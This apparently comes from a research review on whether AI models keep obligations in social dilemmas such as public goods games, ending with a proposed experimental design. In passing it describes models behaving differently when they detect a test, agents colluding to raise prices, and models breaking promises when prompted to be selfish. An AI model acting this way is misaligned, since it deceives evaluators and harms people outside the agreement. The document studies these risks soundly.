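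In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) objected that the result can be explained without anything like human thought, because everything a model writes depends on the text it has just received. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues answered in *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025) that they had claimed only that the model mimics the human effect. Mimicry would be enough to predict behaviour if it extended from opinions about a politician to costly cooperation, but nobody has shown that it does.

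A model may also stand by a decision more firmly if the decision appears to be its own. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a model changed its answer less often when it could see its earlier answer. This effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the earlier answer to a different model, with the model changing its answer 33 per cent of the time when it saw the earlier one and 31 per cent when it didn't. Something similar might make a model stick to an obligation it appears to have accepted. But keeping an obligation in a social dilemma requires a sacrifice that standing by a factual answer doesn't.

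### Rules that models write for themselves

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compares rules that AI models voted for with rules that someone else imposed. Six copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b played a public goods game for 40 rounds. Some groups had no rules. Others could propose rules every ten rounds and adopt them by majority vote. A third set received rules that a computer search had found to work well in earlier simulations. The researchers scored each group on how productive it was, how many players survived regular eliminations and how little they free-rode.

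They also varied the multiplier on the common pot. With a multiplier of 1.5, contributions benefit the group, but with 0.75 each contributed token loses a quarter of its value.

| Pot multiplied by | No rules | Rules chosen by vote | Imposed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The imposed rules did best when cooperation was worthwhile, so this model did not need to choose rules for them to work. But the imposed rules were also stricter. They told players to contribute all 10 tokens and to punish anyone who gave less, while a typical rule from the voting groups asked for at least 7. The experiment therefore tests the effect of strictness as much as the effect of choosing the rules.

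The imposed rules seem to have worked because players obeyed an instruction, rather than because they became more inclined to cooperate. In the last row, players kept contributing even when this destroyed value, much as some people follow a request that harms everyone.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), models that shared a fishery wrote their own rules as short computer programs and voted on them. When fish were plentiful, self-government raised the share of communities that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points. When there were too few fish for everyone to survive, self-government gave no advantage, because the models wrote rules that would have saved the group and then voted them down. A program carried out the rules that passed, so these results show which rules models adopt, but not whether they would keep a rule they could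 break.

The benchmark *M3-BENCH* (2026) comes closer to the human voting experiments. In one task, five models vote on a minimum contribution of 0, 2 or 4 tokens out of 10 and then decide how much to give, and the benchmark records how often they comply with the minimum. Researchers could test whether the vote makes a difference by adding groups in which they impose the same minimum themselves.

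### From the game to real use

A human participant usually plays against other people who have read the same instructions. An AI agent that buys supplies online may deal with agents from several companies, which may have given them different rules or none. In that case, the other agents would not share the obligation assigned to it. Shi and colleagues found that such differences affected earnings when they mixed models in one group. Some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as empty talk, and the resulting gaps in earnings appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten.

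A marketplace operator could solve part of this problem by imposing the same rule on every agent that enters. The Munich experiment on common commitments suggests that shared rules can help people even without enforcement, but its participants could stay out and had a say in the level of the commitment. Agents that a company sends into a market under the market's rules may not be able to stay out or influence those rules.

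Competition is a more serious difference, because companies may drop AI agents that earn less than others, whereas experimenters don't replace participants for earning less. Tewolde doubts that an instruction to give up earnings for others would survive such pressure. When he and his colleagues simulated this competition by letting higher-earning models become more common, GPT-4o disappeared from the population and the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02.

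Changing the game worked better. The score rose to 0.59 when the same models met repeatedly, and to 0.80 when models could agree on payments that depended on what each of them did. These payments make cooperation profitable, so they don't rely on a sense of obligation. A company that can use them may not need to know whether its agents respond to obligations as people do. But these agreements can cover only behaviour that others can observe, and obligations matter most when behaviour can't be observed.

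The groups in Lyon that agreed to lie showed that more cooperation between agents isn't always good for others. Agents that reliably keep agreements with one another could also keep an agreement to raise prices.

### People who cooperate with machines

Several recent experiments are about how people treat machines rather than how machines behave. They are relevant to whether human results can guide expectations about AI systems only where an AI system shares an obligation with people.

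Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, had 236 people play a public goods game in groups of three people and one computer program. The researchers told some groups that the fourth member was an AI system and others that it was a person. People contributed about the same in both cases, and any effect of the label was probably smaller than 5 tokens out of 100. Players saw only the group's total contribution, and they might react differently if they could see what the supposed AI system had contributed.

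In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) had 1,152 participants play a prisoner's dilemma with other people or with language models instructed to be cooperative, selfish or fair. Partners could talk before playing. People cooperated with the fair models about as much as with other people, but less with the other two kinds. They may have seen the always-cooperative models as easy to exploit. Similarly, *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* suggests that people may expect a machine to cooperate but feel less obliged to cooperate in return. People might therefore feel less bound by a rule that also applies to machines.

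Wang and colleagues found that models told to be cooperative always kept their promises, those told to be fair sometimes broke them, and those told to be selfish often did. How reliably a model keeps its promises can thus depend on a short description in its prompt.

### Why tests on models can mislead

Most of these games are famous, so a model's training data probably includes many accounts of, for example, the prisoner's dilemma and what people usually do in it. The model may reproduce the known result without having any general tendency to act that way. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports an example from a classic conformity test in which everyone else gives the same wrong answer. Without the experiment's name in the prompt, gpt-oss-120b never went along with the majority. When the researchers named the experiment, it did so 83 per cent of the time. In an altered version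 of the test, naming the experiment raised conformity only to 39 per cent. A small Llama model barely conformed in any version.

The problem may be less widespread than this suggests. *CogGym* (2026) showed models the materials from published experiments and asked which paper they came from. Proprietary models named the exact title about 3 per cent of the time, and open models almost never did. Recognising a study also didn't seem to make a model's answers more human. However, a model can know how people behave in public goods games without being able to name a paper about them.

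Researchers can check whether a model's behaviour in an experiment holds in other settings by changing the story while keeping the choice equivalent. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) reports that most models answered inconsistently when researchers turned the trolley problem into an equivalent dilemma about an aeroplane. Many also called an action acceptable and then did not take it, or took it after calling it unacceptable. If a model respected its obligations when sharing a common pot of tokens but not when sharing a water tank, its behaviour in the experiment would be a poor guide to what it does at work.

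Small changes in wording can also affect a model's behaviour more than the choice of model does. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) found that, in trust games with three earlier models, telling a model to be selfish or unselfish changed its behaviour more than switching models or games did. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues, by contrast, got similar results with three different character descriptions. A researcher can't know in advance which wordings will matter, and so needs to test more than one version of the prompt.

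A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. In an experiment about obligations, it might comply because a good assistant would do so under observation. People do this too, but it matters less because the human experiments aim to learn about people in general, not to certify how a particular participant will behave in the future.

Developers also keep replacing their models. People today are still much like those who took part in the Siena experiment in 2007, but results for GPT-4o may not apply to its successors. Even modified copies of the same model cooperated at different rates in the network experiment.

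Finally, a thousand runs of one model are not a thousand subjects. *NomicLaw* (2025) makes this point about groups made up of copies of one model, which its researchers excluded from statistical tests because the copies only duplicate each other. The correction for people who play in the same group gives a sense of the scale. If $n$ runs of a model have a correlation of $\rho$, they carry as much information about models in general as

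$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent subjects. With a correlation of 0.3, a thousand runs of one model are worth about 3 subjects, and a million runs would be worth no more. A hundred runs of each of ten unrelated models would be worth about 33. Many runs are still useful for measuring how one particular model behaves, which may be all that a company using that model needs to know.

### A better test

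An experiment on AI models could adapt the random override used with people. It would also need a condition that gives the model a plain instruction, to test whether an obligation has any effect beyond that of the instruction.

| Condition | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| No obligation | The game and its payoffs |
| Plain instruction | The same, and "Contribute 16 tokens" |
| Assigned obligation | The same game, with a requirement that every member contribute at least 16, though any amount is possible |
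| Elected obligation | The same requirement, which the model can accept or decline |
| Override: imposed | The same offer, then a notice that the requirement applies whatever the model answered |
| Override: withheld | The same offer, then a notice that the requirement does not apply whatever the model answered |

The last three conditions could be cleaner than any experiment on people. Once a model has accepted the requirement, the experimenter can save the conversation and continue it three times from that point, each time with a different notice. One notice confirms that the acceptance counts, another imposes the requirement regardless, and the third withdraws it. The three conversations are identical up to the notice, so chance differences in earlier reasoning can't explain a difference in what follows. If the model contributes more when its acceptance counts than when the requirement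 is imposed, the notice must be the cause.

The experimenter would need to write several versions of each notice, matched in length and similar in tone, because a model might react to a curt sentence rather than to losing its choice. All the notices should give the same information about whether the other members are under the requirement. If a model always accepts, whatever the wording, the experimenter should report that, since it casts doubt on whether the model had a choice.

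The game should have an unfamiliar story and unusual payoffs. In some versions, contributing should harm the group, as it did when Niranjani and colleagues multiplied the pot by 0.75. These versions would distinguish a model that cooperates, contributing only where this helps the group, from one that follows the rule and contributes everywhere. The experimenter could also vary what the model learns about other members' contributions, to see whether an obligation still affects the model's behavior when others ignore it.

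Suppose a model contributes 4 tokens with no obligation, 16 after a plain instruction and 15 under an assigned obligation. The obligation clearly raises contributions, but it works as an instruction, and the human experiments add little to what we can expect of the model. If the model instead contributes 16 after the instruction but only 9 under the obligation, it responds differently to an order and to a requirement that it is free to break, as people presumably do. It would then make sense to ask whether it also resembles people in other ways, for example by contributing less after others break the rule.

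The experiment should include models from several developers and treat each model, not each run, as a subject. Even then, models trained on much of the same text are not fully independent. With six or eight model families, the results could show whether an effect is common or specific to one developer's training, but they could not give a precise estimate of its average size. Researchers would need to record the exact version of each model and repeat the main comparisons when a developer replaces a model.
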